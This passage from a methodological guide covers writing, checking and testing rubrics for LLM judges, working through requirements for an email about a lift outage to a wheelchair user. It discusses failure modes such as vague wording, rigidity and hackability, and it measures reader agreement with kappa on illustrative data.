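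To express a demand as a negated sentence, a writer has to forbid the absence of what is demanded, which is close to a double negative. The experiment is therefore good evidence against turning demands into bans, but weaker evidence against a simple ban such as "does not use the word 'travel'". The problem may also matter less with strong judges. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran as a reference, gave both English versions the same verdict on every constructed test case it completed.

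Some judges barely register whether a requirement demands something or forbids it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of requirements for medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 17% of cases for one model's responses and 32% for another's. The judge was a small, dated model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the reversed requirements, so some of the failures may be due to poor reversals. Even so, before relying on bans, an analyst who uses a cheap judge should test a few on responses with known faults.

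A ban is still the natural form for a requirement when the problem is something the response includes, such as an invented phone number, because no list of things to include would exclude it. If a judge has trouble with "contains no contact detail that is absent from the prompt", the analyst can try "every contact detail in the email also appears in the prompt", which means the same without the negatives.

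Some rubrics describe the fault itself and deduct points when it occurs. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the judge must answer "true" to such an item if the response has the problem, and the instructions take several paragraphs to explain that "true" is bad here. It is simpler to word every requirement so that a pass is good. Giving 4 points for the absence of a fault makes every score 4 points higher than deducting 4 for its presence, so responses to one prompt rank the same either way. The drawback of giving points is that even a blank email gets them, so a respectable score can consist partly of points for avoiding faults.

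### One requirement or several

*From Structure to Validity* (2026), which proposes a way to generate and refine rubrics, defines an *atomic* criterion as one "containing exactly one independently fail-able requirement". *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that covers both George Washington's place as the first American president and his two terms in office. This criterion should be split in two, since a response can get one fact right and leave out the other. If the facts stay combined, one judge might pass such a response and another fail it, and the analyst couldn't tell from either verdict which fact was missing.

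The analyst divides a broad requirement into parts that are each necessary and that together cover the whole. For example, "The email tells Ms Okafor what she needs to know about the outage" divides into the dates, the help with shopping and her access to the building. The parts do not include who is repairing the lift, because an acceptable email can leave that out.

Requirements can also be split too finely. With separate requirements for the first weekday, the first date, the last weekday, the last date and the month, email C would fail five times for one fault. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) explicitly forbids two criteria from penalising the same error. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, also rules out overlapping criteria so that the total doesn't count anything twice.

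By the strict definition, "gives both dates" should perhaps be two requirements, since an email can include the start date and omit the end date. Splitting it would give such an email half the points, but the email would be much less than half as useful to Ms Okafor, who still would not know when she could use the lift again. Dash and colleagues analyse this problem with partial credit formally. A response that meets two of three essential requirements earns two thirds of the reward, although strictly it has failed. A working rule is to split a requirement when failing each part does separate harm, and to keep it whole when the reader needs all the parts together. "Gives both dates" is therefore one requirement under this rule.

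The evidence on splitting is mixed, and the strength of the judge seems to explain part of the difference. When Dash and colleagues used a judge with 20 billion parameters, training on checklists led to 84.2% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% for training on one overall verdict. With a judge of 120 billion parameters, the overall verdict did slightly better, 85.6% against 85.0%. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) reports that judges became more accurate with a method that repeatedly splits coarse criteria and removes overlapping ones, but splitting was only one part of that method.

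*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports an exception for tasks that demand completeness. Judges who used a detailed rubric to assess the whole response did better than judges who assessed small items separately, because an omission is hard to see in any one part. This suggests that after writing the separate items, the analyst should reread a response as the recipient would and ask whether anything the recipient needs is still missing.

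### Writing the expected facts into the requirement

A judge should be able to apply a requirement without looking anything up. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* include both "Mentions the capital city of Canada", which leaves the judge to supply the answer, and "Mentions that the capital city of Canada is Ottawa", which states it. If several answers are acceptable, the requirement can list them. An example in *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, a guide by the training-data supplier Outlier, names all three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics and accepts any one of them.

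Zhang and colleagues call a requirement *constitutive* if a judge can check it using only its text and the response, and *presupposing* if the judge must also use their own knowledge. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is constitutive. "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" is presupposing, because the judge has to know what an accurate explanation would be. The researchers measured how well four model judges agreed with a fifth, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 on constitutive requirements and 0.61 on presupposing ones. All four judges agreed more with the fifth on constitutive requirements, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 59 presupposing requirements, compared with 5,327 constitutive ones.

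If the fact in a requirement is wrong, judges who apply it consistently will fail correct responses. In the same paper, a model narrowed a general question about testosterone to one about the exact limit in a 2018 medical guideline, and the resulting rubric required a particular figure. All four sampled responses failed. The researchers attribute such items to references that no model can check. An analyst should copy facts from the prompt where possible, as with the two dates, and check any others in a source.

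### The dispute over generality

Advice conflicts on whether to write facts into requirements. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model derive rubrics by comparing better and worse responses. The model could note temporarily that the better response correctly called Zeus a myth, but then had to replace that note with a universal principle. They instructed the model, "Any rubric item that references concrete facts, names, events, or topics is INVALID." Zhang and colleagues also compared better and worse responses, but told their model to put every detail that the judge needs into the requirement.

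The first approach can produce very broad principles. For a prompt asking for a vivid description of a character, one rubric includes "Maintain a consistent tone" and "Avoid unnecessary elaboration", which would suit almost any piece of writing. The ban on topics also doesn't seem to apply to demands that the prompt states openly. For example, a rubric for a question about removing carbon dioxide from the air first requires the response to say whether the technology is a significant financial venture.

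In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), the education researcher James Popham calls very specific criteria "essentially worthless" for teaching, because pupils can't use them on the next task. In one of his examples, pupils look at a cross-section of a vacuum flask and name the materials people had to invent before such flasks could come into wide use. The marking criteria apply only to that picture. Popham accepts that such criteria probably make marking faster and more consistent. He considers very general criteria no better for teaching, because pupils can't learn from a phrase like "a superior response" what makes work good. He prefers three to five criteria that a teacher can teach and pupils can apply to many similar tasks.

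Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. An analyst grading responses to one prompt should include the specific facts in the requirement, because it won't be used for any other prompt and a vague requirement would make the grades less reliable. Someone writing guidance for people, or a standing list for every email a building manager sends, needs criteria closer to Popham's, such as "gives the start and end of any disruption". Liu and colleagues also want general criteria, because they use their rubrics to train a model that writes rubrics for new prompts, and a fact about Zeus would not help with most of those prompts.

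Training a model to write better responses is the harder case, because Popham's argument suggests that a model trained on narrow requirements would learn only the answers to its training prompts. However, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on specific requirements for 8,000 prompts, and its average score on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, although the training had not covered those subjects. A plausible explanation is that with thousands of different prompts, memorising any one answer helps the model little, so it has to learn what the requirements have in common.

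Popham may still be partly right. When the researchers trained on the original prompts instead of more focused versions, the average rose only to 58.1. About 67% of the requirements for the original prompts checked a specific fact, compared with 38% for the focused prompts, which had more requirements about the steps of an argument. Transfer was greater with fewer fact checks, but the prompts also differed and each figure comes from a single run.

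An analyst can write a specific requirement and still keep the general lesson, which is often already in the note on harm from the second step. For example, "She can't plan around the outage" applies to any notice about a lift, a road or a water supply. The requirement includes the dates "9 March and 13 March" so that a judge can grade this particular notice.

### Hard rules, principles and weights

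A *hard rule*, such as the 120-word limit, is mandatory, and a response either meets it or doesn't. A *principle*, such as respectful tone, is a quality that a response has to some degree. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by origin instead, so a hard rule is a demand that the prompt states, and a principle is a quality inferred from what makes some responses better. The two definitions classify essential but unstated demands differently. For example, the manager's prompt doesn't mention how Ms Okafor will leave the building, but she needs that information, so it makes sense to treat including it as a hard rule.

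Separating the two kinds helps a judge avoid choosing a response for its detail or vividness when it breaks an explicit limit. In the character example, the prompt asked for fewer than two paragraphs. Two existing judge models preferred a longer response that broke the limit, one because it was more detailed and the other because it was more vivid. The judge that Liu and colleagues trained checked the limit first and chose the shorter response.

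Principles are harder to mark pass or fail, because the judge has to decide how much is enough. One item in *Autorubric* gave credit for a partial explanation. The model judge tended to accept explanations that the human grader rejected, and their agreement was worse than chance (kappa = −0.385). An analyst can reduce this problem by first finding the specific behaviour that made the tone or explanation bad, then deciding whether a principle is still needed.

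The weight should reflect how much harm a failure does. Zhang and colleagues give every explicit constraint in the prompt the top weight of 3, including word limits. This is easy to apply, but it treats an email that runs a few words over the limit as being as bad as one without dates. Outlier more usefully compares requirements to the ingredients in a biscuit recipe, where flour is essential, vanilla is a welcome extra, and nuts are dangerous if the recipe is for a child with a nut allergy. Even a large weight doesn't make a requirement mandatory, because a response can make up the lost points by meeting other requirements. If a failure should rule out a response, the analyst has to say so separately from the weighted sum.

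### The six requirements for the email

The notes and the analyst's list of demands lead to this first version of the rubric:

| | The email … | Weight | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | gives both dates of the outage, 9 March and 13 March | 5 | "Next week" in C, and the dates in the prompt |
| R2 | has at most 120 words | 2 | The length of B, and the limit in the prompt |
| R3 | contains no contact detail that is absent from the prompt | 4 | The phone number in A |
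| R4 | is respectful in tone | 1 | "Minor inconvenience" in D |
| R5 | says how Ms Okafor can get in and out of the building, or asks what she needs to do so | 5 | Her wheelchair, her floor and the length of the outage |
| R6 | offers help with shopping deliveries | 3 | The offer in the prompt |

R1 and R5 have the highest weight because without them Ms Okafor can't plan her week or may be unable to leave home. R3 gets 4 because an invented contact detail could leave her without help when she needs it, but the rest of the email would still be useful. If the email omitted the offer of shopping, she would miss out on some practical help. The manager set the length limit explicitly, but an email that exceeded it would only take her a little longer to read. R4 has a weight of 1 mainly because "respectful" is still too vague for judges to apply consistently, and the analyst can reconsider the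 weight once the wording is more precise.

R6 did not come from a criticism, because all four emails include the offer. If the analyst had turned only the criticisms into requirements, a later email could have left out the offer without penalty. The prompt-derived list therefore adds demands that the first models happened to meet, as well as those they all missed.

R5 belongs to the second group. None of the four emails mentions access, so comparing them for differences or shared content could not have produced it. A list of the prompt's explicit demands would miss it too, because R5 depends on combining Ms Okafor's wheelchair, her floor and the length of the outage. If she lived on the ground floor, leaving out access would probably not be a fault.

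The second half of R5 comes from the fifth step. The manager supplied no arrangement for access, so if R5 required the email to describe one, only emails that invented one would pass. An email that asks "Will you need to leave the building that week, and what help would you need?" is a good response written differently, and it should pass. A warning to the manager outside the email would also be useful, but Ms Okafor would never see it, so R5 doesn't accept it as a substitute.

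An email that promises a nonexistent stairlift would still pass R5, and R3 doesn't prohibit the invention because it covers only contact details.

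## Removing vague and subjective wording

The first version of the rubric still requires the email to be "respectful in tone", and two careful judges could disagree about whether an email is. An analyst can find most such wording by reviewing the rubric before anyone grades a response with it. The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), uses *verification* for checking that requirements are well formed and *validation* for checking that they define what people actually want. "The email has exactly 97 words" would pass verification because it is clear, but fail validation because nobody wants that exact length.

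The best reviewer is someone who hasn't read the responses. The analyst wrote "respectful" while thinking of the phrase "minor inconvenience" in email D, so the word seems clear to the analyst. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández et al., 2016) makes the same point about software requirements: wording that is unambiguous to its author can be unclear to the people who have to use it.

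### Subjective wording and ungrounded checks

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults in rubrics and gives a decision rule for each. A requirement is *subjective* if it depends on an evaluative word such as "clear", "appropriate" or "professional" and nothing in the rubric specifies what the word means. One example awards ten points if "the summary is clear and sufficiently detailed". A requirement with an evaluative word passes the review if the rubric adds examples or a meaningful decision rule, even if applying it still takes some judgment.

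A requirement is *ungrounded* if it asks the judge to check a fact but leaves out what the judge needs for the check. This can happen in three ways:

- The expected answer is missing. "Totals are correct" is no help to a judge with 30 invoices and no list of totals.
- The check has no limits. "All facts are true" leaves open which claims to check, which sources to trust and how many errors to allow.
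- The method of measurement is missing. Whether a document has "exactly 20 pages" depends on the font and the margins.

The analyst grounds a factual check by looking something up, but somebody has to decide what a subjective word should mean for this task.

In the rubric for the email, R1 is already grounded because it includes the two dates. R2 gives an exact limit but has the same problem as the page count. An email with 116 words of text and a six-word subject line passes or fails depending on whether the subject line counts. The manager's prompt doesn't settle this, so the analyst should choose the more lenient reading to avoid penalising a model for a reasonable interpretation. R2 becomes "has at most 120 words, not counting the subject line".

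### Four kinds of anchor

An *anchor* fixes what a subjective word means. Qi and colleagues accept four kinds:

| Anchor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| List | The email gives full details of the outage. | The email says that the lift will be out of service and gives the first and last day. |
| Threshold | The email is short. | The email has at most 120 words, not counting the subject line. |
| Examples | The email offers help graciously. | The email offers help graciously. Pass: "We can arrange for your shopping to be brought up." Fail: "If you really can't manage, let us know." |
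| Decision rule | The offer of help is easy to accept. | The offer of help is easy to accept. Count it as easy if Ms Okafor can accept by replying to the email. |

A threshold leaves the judge the least to decide, but the number needs a reason, which here is the manager's instruction. A list leaves almost as little to decide, though a judge who follows it will ignore anything the analyst forgot. Examples suit qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, and the most useful examples are close to the boundary between pass and fail. A decision rule takes more thought to write, but it can settle cases the analyst didn't foresee.

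A vague term often indicates how to clarify it. Jama Software's *Writing Good Requirements*, a guide to ambiguous terms, recommends replacing "better" or "faster" with an amount. For terms that can't sensibly be given as amounts, such as "reasonable" or "where appropriate", it recommends explaining how to make the judgment.

### Words to search for

Engineers have compiled lists of suspicious words for this kind of review. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard has a section on the language of requirements, and Femmer and colleagues used the criteria in its 2011 edition to define nine "requirements smells", which are wordings that suggest a fault but don't prove one.

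| Smell | Typical wording | How it might appear in a rubric for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "user friendly", "easy to use" | is easy to read |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | "almost always", "significant" | mentions any significant disruption |
| Loopholes | "as far as possible" | gives the dates as far as possible |
| Open-ended terms | "sufficient" | gives sufficient information |
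| Superlatives | "highest" | uses the kindest wording |
| Comparatives | "more exact" | is warmer than a standard notice |
| Negative statements | "must not" | does not alarm the reader |
| Vague pronouns | "which", "it" | mentions the lift and the entrance and says when it reopens |
| Incomplete references | a source without a location | follows the usual house style |

The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* adds many single words, including "adequate", "appropriate", "small", "large" and "clearly", and cautions against words ending in "-ly" in general. INCOSE (2026), the professional body for systems engineers, has separate rules against vague terms, escape clauses and open-ended clauses.

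Even the word "should" can be a loophole. NASA uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals. In one of the company documents that Femmer and colleagues examined, 16 of the 19 loopholes were uses of the German equivalent of "should". Rubric writers can avoid this by using the plain present tense, as in "The email gives both dates".

A program can search for these words, but a person has to decide which results matter. Femmer and colleagues built such a program and ran it on more than 250,000 words of requirements from three German companies and 51 student projects. It flagged about 44 passages per thousand words. The researchers checked 616 of these by hand and found that, averaged over the types of problem, 59% were genuine. The figure was 96% for subjective language, but only about a quarter to a third for negative statements and vague pronouns. About half of the comparatives were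 harmless, often because they set an exact condition such as "more than 1 second". In a smaller sample that the researchers searched by hand, the program had found 82% of the problems.

In the email rubric, a similar program might flag "most" in "at most 120 words" as a superlative, although the phrase sets an exact limit. It could also miss "respectful", the real problem, because that word isn't on NASA's list. Word lists are good for catching loopholes and habits, but the analyst still has to apply the decision rule to every evaluative word, listed or not.

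### Anchors that are too rigid or too easy to satisfy

Anchoring a word can make a requirement worse. Qi and colleagues give several examples of good anchoring, including a rubric for a professional email declining a meeting. It awards two points if the email declines and proposes another time. That is easy to check, but the prompt doesn't ask for another time, and somebody who doesn't want the meeting at all could write an excellent email without one. They call a requirement *rigid* if it is stricter or narrower than the prompt justifies, so their example arguably replaces a vague requirement with a rigid one.

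People may be especially prone to writing requirements that exclude good answers. In an earlier round of labelling, 63.2% of the rubrics written by people had requirements that were rigid or aimed at the wrong objective, compared with 20.0% of those generated by models. Subjective wording was more common in the models' rubrics (86.7%) than in people's (52.6%). The samples were small and covered different tasks, but we would expect this pattern if writers who try harder to be specific also exclude more good answers.

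NASA suggests asking what the worst result would be if a tolerance were doubled or tripled. Suppose the analyst makes "mentions the help prominently" precise by requiring the offer of shopping to appear in the first 40 words. Doubling the limit to 80 would do Ms Okafor no harm, so the analyst has no good reason for the limit and should drop it. Doubling the overall word limit would do little harm either, but the manager set that limit, and a requirement is not rigid if its strictness comes from the prompt.

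The other danger is an anchor that replaces a quality with something easy to inflate. Qi and colleagues call a rubric *hackable* if a poor response could easily earn a top score this way. Their example awards five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for at least ten disadvantages, whether or not any are relevant. A count can work if each item must also meet a standard. Their repaired example awards a point for each of five study tips, but each tip must be distinct and include a concrete example of how to apply it.

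The analyst might anchor "acknowledges the difficulty" by requiring the word "inconvenience". Email D, which calls the outage a "minor inconvenience", would then earn the point for the phrase that made it bad. The reviewer can catch such anchors by trying to write the worst email that would still get full marks. This is especially important if the rubric will be used for training.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

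Qi and colleagues developed their classification by reading and criticising rubrics, much as an analyst does with responses. They collected 85 rubrics from five sources, two with rubrics written by people and three with rubrics generated by models, and divided them into four groups. Three experts each annotated every rubric, giving 255 annotations.

For the first group, the experts wrote free-form criticisms without any categories. The researchers shuffled these, passed them to GPT-5.2 in batches of five and asked it to propose failure modes, which the experts then revised. For each later group, the experts labelled the rubrics with the current categories, noted faults that no category covered and criticised the categories themselves. They stopped when new rubrics no longer led to new modes or substantial changes. The current version has nine:

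| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | An evaluative word has no anchor. | "Is respectful in tone" |
| Ungrounded verification | A factual check has no expected answer, source or method. | "Gives the correct dates" |
| Non-atomic | One item combines several requirements. | "Gives the dates and offers help" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the prompt requires. | Nothing about the shopping |
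| Rigid | An item is narrower than the prompt justifies. | "Gives the dates in the first sentence" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items score the same behaviour. | "Gives both dates" and "omits neither date" |
| Hackability | A response can score well by inflating something superficial. | "Mentions the wheelchair at least twice" |
| Misaligned | An item grades the wrong objective or assumes something false. | "Explains the history of the lift" |
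| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items can make up for failing an essential one. | 5 points for length, 1 for the dates |

The list has nine modes partly because GPT-5.2 was instructed to give seven to ten and to merge similar ones when in doubt. It is still useful for reviewing a rubric. The analyst can check each requirement for faulty wording, then compare the whole rubric with the prompt to find gaps, overlaps and misplaced weights.

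### Checking whether a requirement is essential

A requirement can be perfectly clear and still not matter. In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed asking a panel of experts whether each item on a test or checklist is essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The *content validity ratio* summarises their answers as

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who answer "essential". The ratio is 1 if everybody says so, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If four of five building managers call the offer of shopping essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

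That is weaker support than it looks, because five is a very small panel. *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) calculates how many experts must agree for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If five people answered by tossing a coin, at least four would say "essential" 19% of the time, and all five would do so 3% of the time. With the usual limit of 5%, a panel of five therefore has to be unanimous. A panel of ten needs nine votes, and a panel of 20 needs 15.

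The coin toss is a strict standard for a question with three answers. If five experts each picked an answer at random, four or more would say "essential" only 4.5% of the time. By that standard, four of five, a ratio of 0.6, would just pass. An analyst with five colleagues should treat the ratio as a quick summary of opinion, not a test. Lawshe's method also discards items that fall short, while a weighted rubric can keep a useful but inessential requirement and give it fewer points.

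### The experiment with damaged rubrics

Qi and colleagues used this ratio in an experiment on whether numbers computed from a rubric can be used to identify its faults. They took 60 rubrics written by experts, some for professional documents and others for technical computer tasks, and made eight damaged versions of each, one for each type of fault. To make a requirement subjective, for example, they had a language model remove its quantities and exact values and insert words such as "clear" or "reasonable". To make a rubric incomplete, they deleted requirements.

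They then calculated 17 numerical signals, including the number of requirements, their average content validity ratio, their relevance to the task and how much they overlapped. GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel behind the ratios. A simple statistical classifier using these signals identified the kind of damage correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a strong language model that had to name the damage directly and 12.5% for random guessing among the eight kinds.

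An analyst shouldn't expect 75% on a first draft, because the researchers compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, and a first draft has no original to compare with. The comparison makes some faults easy to identify. Deleting requirements shortened the rubrics by 7.3 items on average, duplicating them added 7.3, and merging them removed 3.9, so a change in length is a strong clue to three of the eight kinds of damage. Real rubrics also tend to have several faults at once, while each damaged rubric had only one.

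The most useful result for a reviewer is that the panel noticed some faults much more than others. Its ratios fell sharply when the researchers made requirements rigid, misaligned or easy to inflate, and three models from other companies gave similar ratings. Subjective and ungrounded wording barely affected the signals. This makes sense because "the summary is clear" sounds just as essential as a precise version of the same requirement. Asking colleagues what is essential can therefore expose a bad anchor, but a reviewer needs to check for vague wording separately.

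Neither check is enough for the weights. When the researchers moved points from essential requirements to minor ones without changing any text, 16 of the 17 signals didn't respond. They then compared weights with panel ratings in the 48 original expert rubrics where this was possible. In 10 of those, the weights tended to be higher for requirements the panel considered less essential. Since the panel was simulated, some of these disagreements may be the panel's mistakes rather than the experts'.

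Without a panel, the analyst can calculate the score of a response that fails one essential requirement and passes everything else. The weights in the email rubric add up to 20, so an email that fails only R1, which is worth 5, still scores 15/20, or 75%. If 75% would count as acceptable, the analyst should make R1 mandatory.

### How common the faults are in medical rubrics

Requirements written by experts can also have these faults. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used language models to look for them in medical benchmarks, with an earlier version of the classification that combined rigid and misaligned requirements. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 requirements written by physicians for 525 conversations, and MentalHealthBench has 5,262 written by experts for 1,215 conversations.

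| Fault | HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 | HealthBench Professional, majority of five models | MentalHealthBench, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% | 43.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Missing criteria (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% | 64.0% |

The models disagreed so much that the exact rates mean little. Depending on the model, between 1.6% and 41.9% of HealthBench Professional was judged hackable, and between 12.4% and 89.7% of its rubrics were judged to do too little to separate good responses from bad ones. The average kappa between pairs of models on which items had a given fault was 0.08 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. The same models agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, when they graded responses with those supposedly faulty requirements. Either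 many of the faults do little harm, or the models read ambiguous wording the same way.

Two of the high rates have plausible innocent explanations. HealthBench Professional has only about two requirements per conversation, so almost any conversation will involve something they don't cover. Physicians also write requirements from medical knowledge that the conversation doesn't mention, and a model that checks only for explicit demands may label these rigid. It could make the same mistake with R5, because the manager never mentions how Ms Okafor will leave the building. R5 isn't rigid, because the definition exempts needs that a reader can reasonably infer from the prompt.

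Dixit and Hosseini tested only one fault, non-atomic requirements, to see whether correcting it changes scores. Correcting it changed the scores but not the ranking of the models. Nobody has yet shown how much subjective wording distorts the scores on these benchmarks. For now, a model's list of suspected faults is best used to decide which requirements a person should reread.

### When to leave room for judgment

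Some qualities can't be reduced to a list or a number. A condolence letter can mention the person who died, offer help and avoid clichés, and still sound cold. If the analyst keeps adding conditions to exclude cold letters, the rubric will eventually exclude some warm ones too. It is better to keep such qualities as principles and anchor them with examples, which the decision rule for subjective wording allows.

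For the letter, the principle might be "The letter is personal to this reader". A passing example could be "I still use the recipe your mother gave me", and a failing one "Your mother will be missed by all who knew her". The analyst should add a second, quite different passing example, such as a plain sentence about sitting with the mother in hospital, because a judge who sees only the first may start to look for recipes. It also helps to explain the difference, for example by saying that only someone who knew her could have written the passing lines.

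An analyst should keep a subjective word in a requirement when the quality it describes matters to the person who receives the response and every precise substitute would fail good responses or pass bad ones. They shouldn't keep it merely because nobody has thought about what it means. For example, "The email is professional" may mean only that the email has a greeting and no spelling mistakes, in which case the analyst should require those two things. If the requirement remains a principle, the analyst also has to test it on actual responses to find out whether different readers apply it in the same way.

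### Rewriting R4

R4 currently requires the email to be "respectful in tone". The note behind it is much more specific. Email D called the outage a "minor inconvenience", although it could keep Ms Okafor indoors for five days. The analyst can therefore replace the general word with the behaviour that caused the complaint:

> R4: The email does not describe the outage as minor, small or brief.

Email D fails this version, and a judge can point to the phrase that made it fail. A mechanical search would wrongly flag two words in the new wording, "not" and "small" (which is on NASA's list). The requirement uses "small" only to identify what the email must avoid, so the judge doesn't have to decide how small something is. The "not" is harmless because it belongs to a simple ban.

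However, the new R4 covers much less than the old one, as a few possible sentences show:

| Sentence in an email | Is it respectful? | Result under the new R4 |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a minor inconvenience." | No | Fail |
| "It's only five days, so please be patient." | No | Probably pass, though a judge might treat "only" as meaning "brief" |
| "Someone in your condition is better off at home anyway." | No | Pass |
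| "We know this is not a minor problem for you." | Yes | Pass, unless the judge just searches for "minor" |
| "We will keep the outage as brief as possible." | Yes | Unclear |

The last two sentences need only a small addition, such as "Judge the meaning, not the presence of the words. A promise to keep the outage brief is acceptable." The analyst could catch "only five days" by adding "or in any other way suggest that it hardly matters", but that would bring back some of the vagueness.

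The sentence about Ms Okafor's condition shows a more serious loss. It is more insulting than anything in email D, yet it passes the new R4 because it doesn't describe the outage. An email that is curt throughout also passes. A model trained with the new R4 would learn to avoid belittling the outage, but not to treat Ms Okafor with respect.

The narrower version is still better for a pass-or-fail list because judges can apply it consistently and it catches the fault that occurred. The broader idea of respect can remain a principle that a person considers when reading the highest-scoring emails, with the sentence about her condition as a failing example. R4 keeps its weight of 1 until the analyst has tried it on the responses.

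## Testing the requirements on responses and revising them

So far the analyst has only checked the wording of the six requirements. Grading responses with them can reveal faults that are hard to see from the wording alone, such as a requirement that fails a good email or passes a dangerous one.

### Grading the four emails

The quickest test is to grade the responses that the requirements came from.

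| | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: both dates | 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| R2: at most 120 words | 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| R3: no invented contact detail | 4 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| R4: outage not described as minor | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| R5: access to the building | 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| R6: help with shopping | 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
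| Requirements passed | | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Weighted score | 20 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 14 |

Each email fails R5 and the requirement that came from its own fault. The analyst should expect at least this. If C had passed R1, something would have gone wrong in turning the criticism into a requirement.

The four emails tie without weights, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights. C belongs at the bottom because it gives no dates, and A belongs only slightly above it because it contains an invented number. But putting D above B is hard to defend, since the extra 44 words in B take Ms Okafor a few seconds to read, while D belittles a serious problem.

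D comes first because R4 has a weight of only 1, which the analyst chose when R4's wording was still vague. With the more precise wording, R4 can have a weight of 3. The total is then 22, and B scores 15 to D's 14. The analyst should make this change because of the harm to Ms Okafor, since adjusting weights just to get the expected order would teach the analyst nothing.

It isn't worth spending long on the weights, though. *From Structure to Validity* compared four ways of weighting and combining the same verdicts. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses varied by only one percentage point with one judge and two with another.

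### Measuring agreement between two readers

The analyst knows what each requirement is supposed to mean, so somebody else has to test them too. For example, the analyst could collect five new responses from each of the four models and have two people grade all 20 separately. It helps to let the graders answer "can't tell", as *Autorubric* does with its "cannot assess" verdict. Several such answers to one requirement suggest that the requirement lacks a fact or a clear boundary.

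The share of identical verdicts overstates how well two readers agree, because they would sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. These are invented results for the two versions of R4:

| Wording of R4 | Both pass | Both fail | Only reader 1 passes | Only reader 2 passes | κ |
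|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is respectful in tone" | 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.13 |
| "does not describe the outage as minor, small or brief" | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

With the vague wording, the readers agree on 12 of 20 emails, so pₒ is 0.60. Reader 1 passes 14 emails and reader 2 passes 12. If they had given out those verdicts at random, both would have passed an email 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time and both would have failed it 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.13, which means the readers agree barely more often than they would by chance. With the new wording, pₒ is 0.90, pₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.76.

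For comparison, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, report a kappa of 0.81 between two groups of people who applied requirements to research reports and records of coding agents. They had removed unclear requirements beforehand and trained the hired annotators, so 0.76 is a good result. But with only 20 emails, the plausible ranges for kappa are wide, roughly −0.3 to 0.6 for the old wording and 0.45 to 1 for the new.

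The analyst should calculate kappa for each requirement, because an average can hide the ones with low agreement. In *Autorubric*, two model judges grading research reports had an overall kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but only 14 to 15% of those about depth or listing items.

Kappa is misleading when almost every response gets the same verdict. Suppose both readers pass 18 emails on R6 and each fails one that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the emails, as they did with the new R4, but kappa is −0.05. To test such a requirement, the analyst needs some emails that clearly fail it.

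A high kappa also doesn't show that a requirement measures the right thing. The new R4 covers less than the old one, so agreement improved partly because the question is easier.

The disagreements are often more useful than the number. Suppose the two that remain are about "We will keep the outage as brief as possible" and "It's only five days, so please be patient". The analyst can settle both by adding these sentences to R4 as examples, the first as a pass and the second as a fail.

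### Trying a model that the analyst hasn't read

All the responses so far come from the four models that shaped the rubric, so the next test uses a response from a new model. Suppose its email, E, has 104 words, gives both dates, offers help with shopping and adds, "We have installed a temporary stairlift so that you can come and go as usual."

E passes every requirement and scores 20 out of 20, but it is the most dangerous of the five emails. There is no stairlift, and Ms Okafor might keep a hospital appointment that week because she believes there is one.

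R3 still covers only contact details, so the analyst broadens it to include offers of help:

> R3: Every contact detail and offer of help in the email also appears in the prompt. An invitation to reply or a question about what she needs does not count as a contact detail or an offer of help.

The second sentence protects emails that ask about access, as R5 encourages. E now fails R3 but still scores 18 out of 22, or 82%, with R4's new weight. The analyst therefore makes R1, R3 and R5 mandatory, so an email that fails any of them is unacceptable whatever its score.

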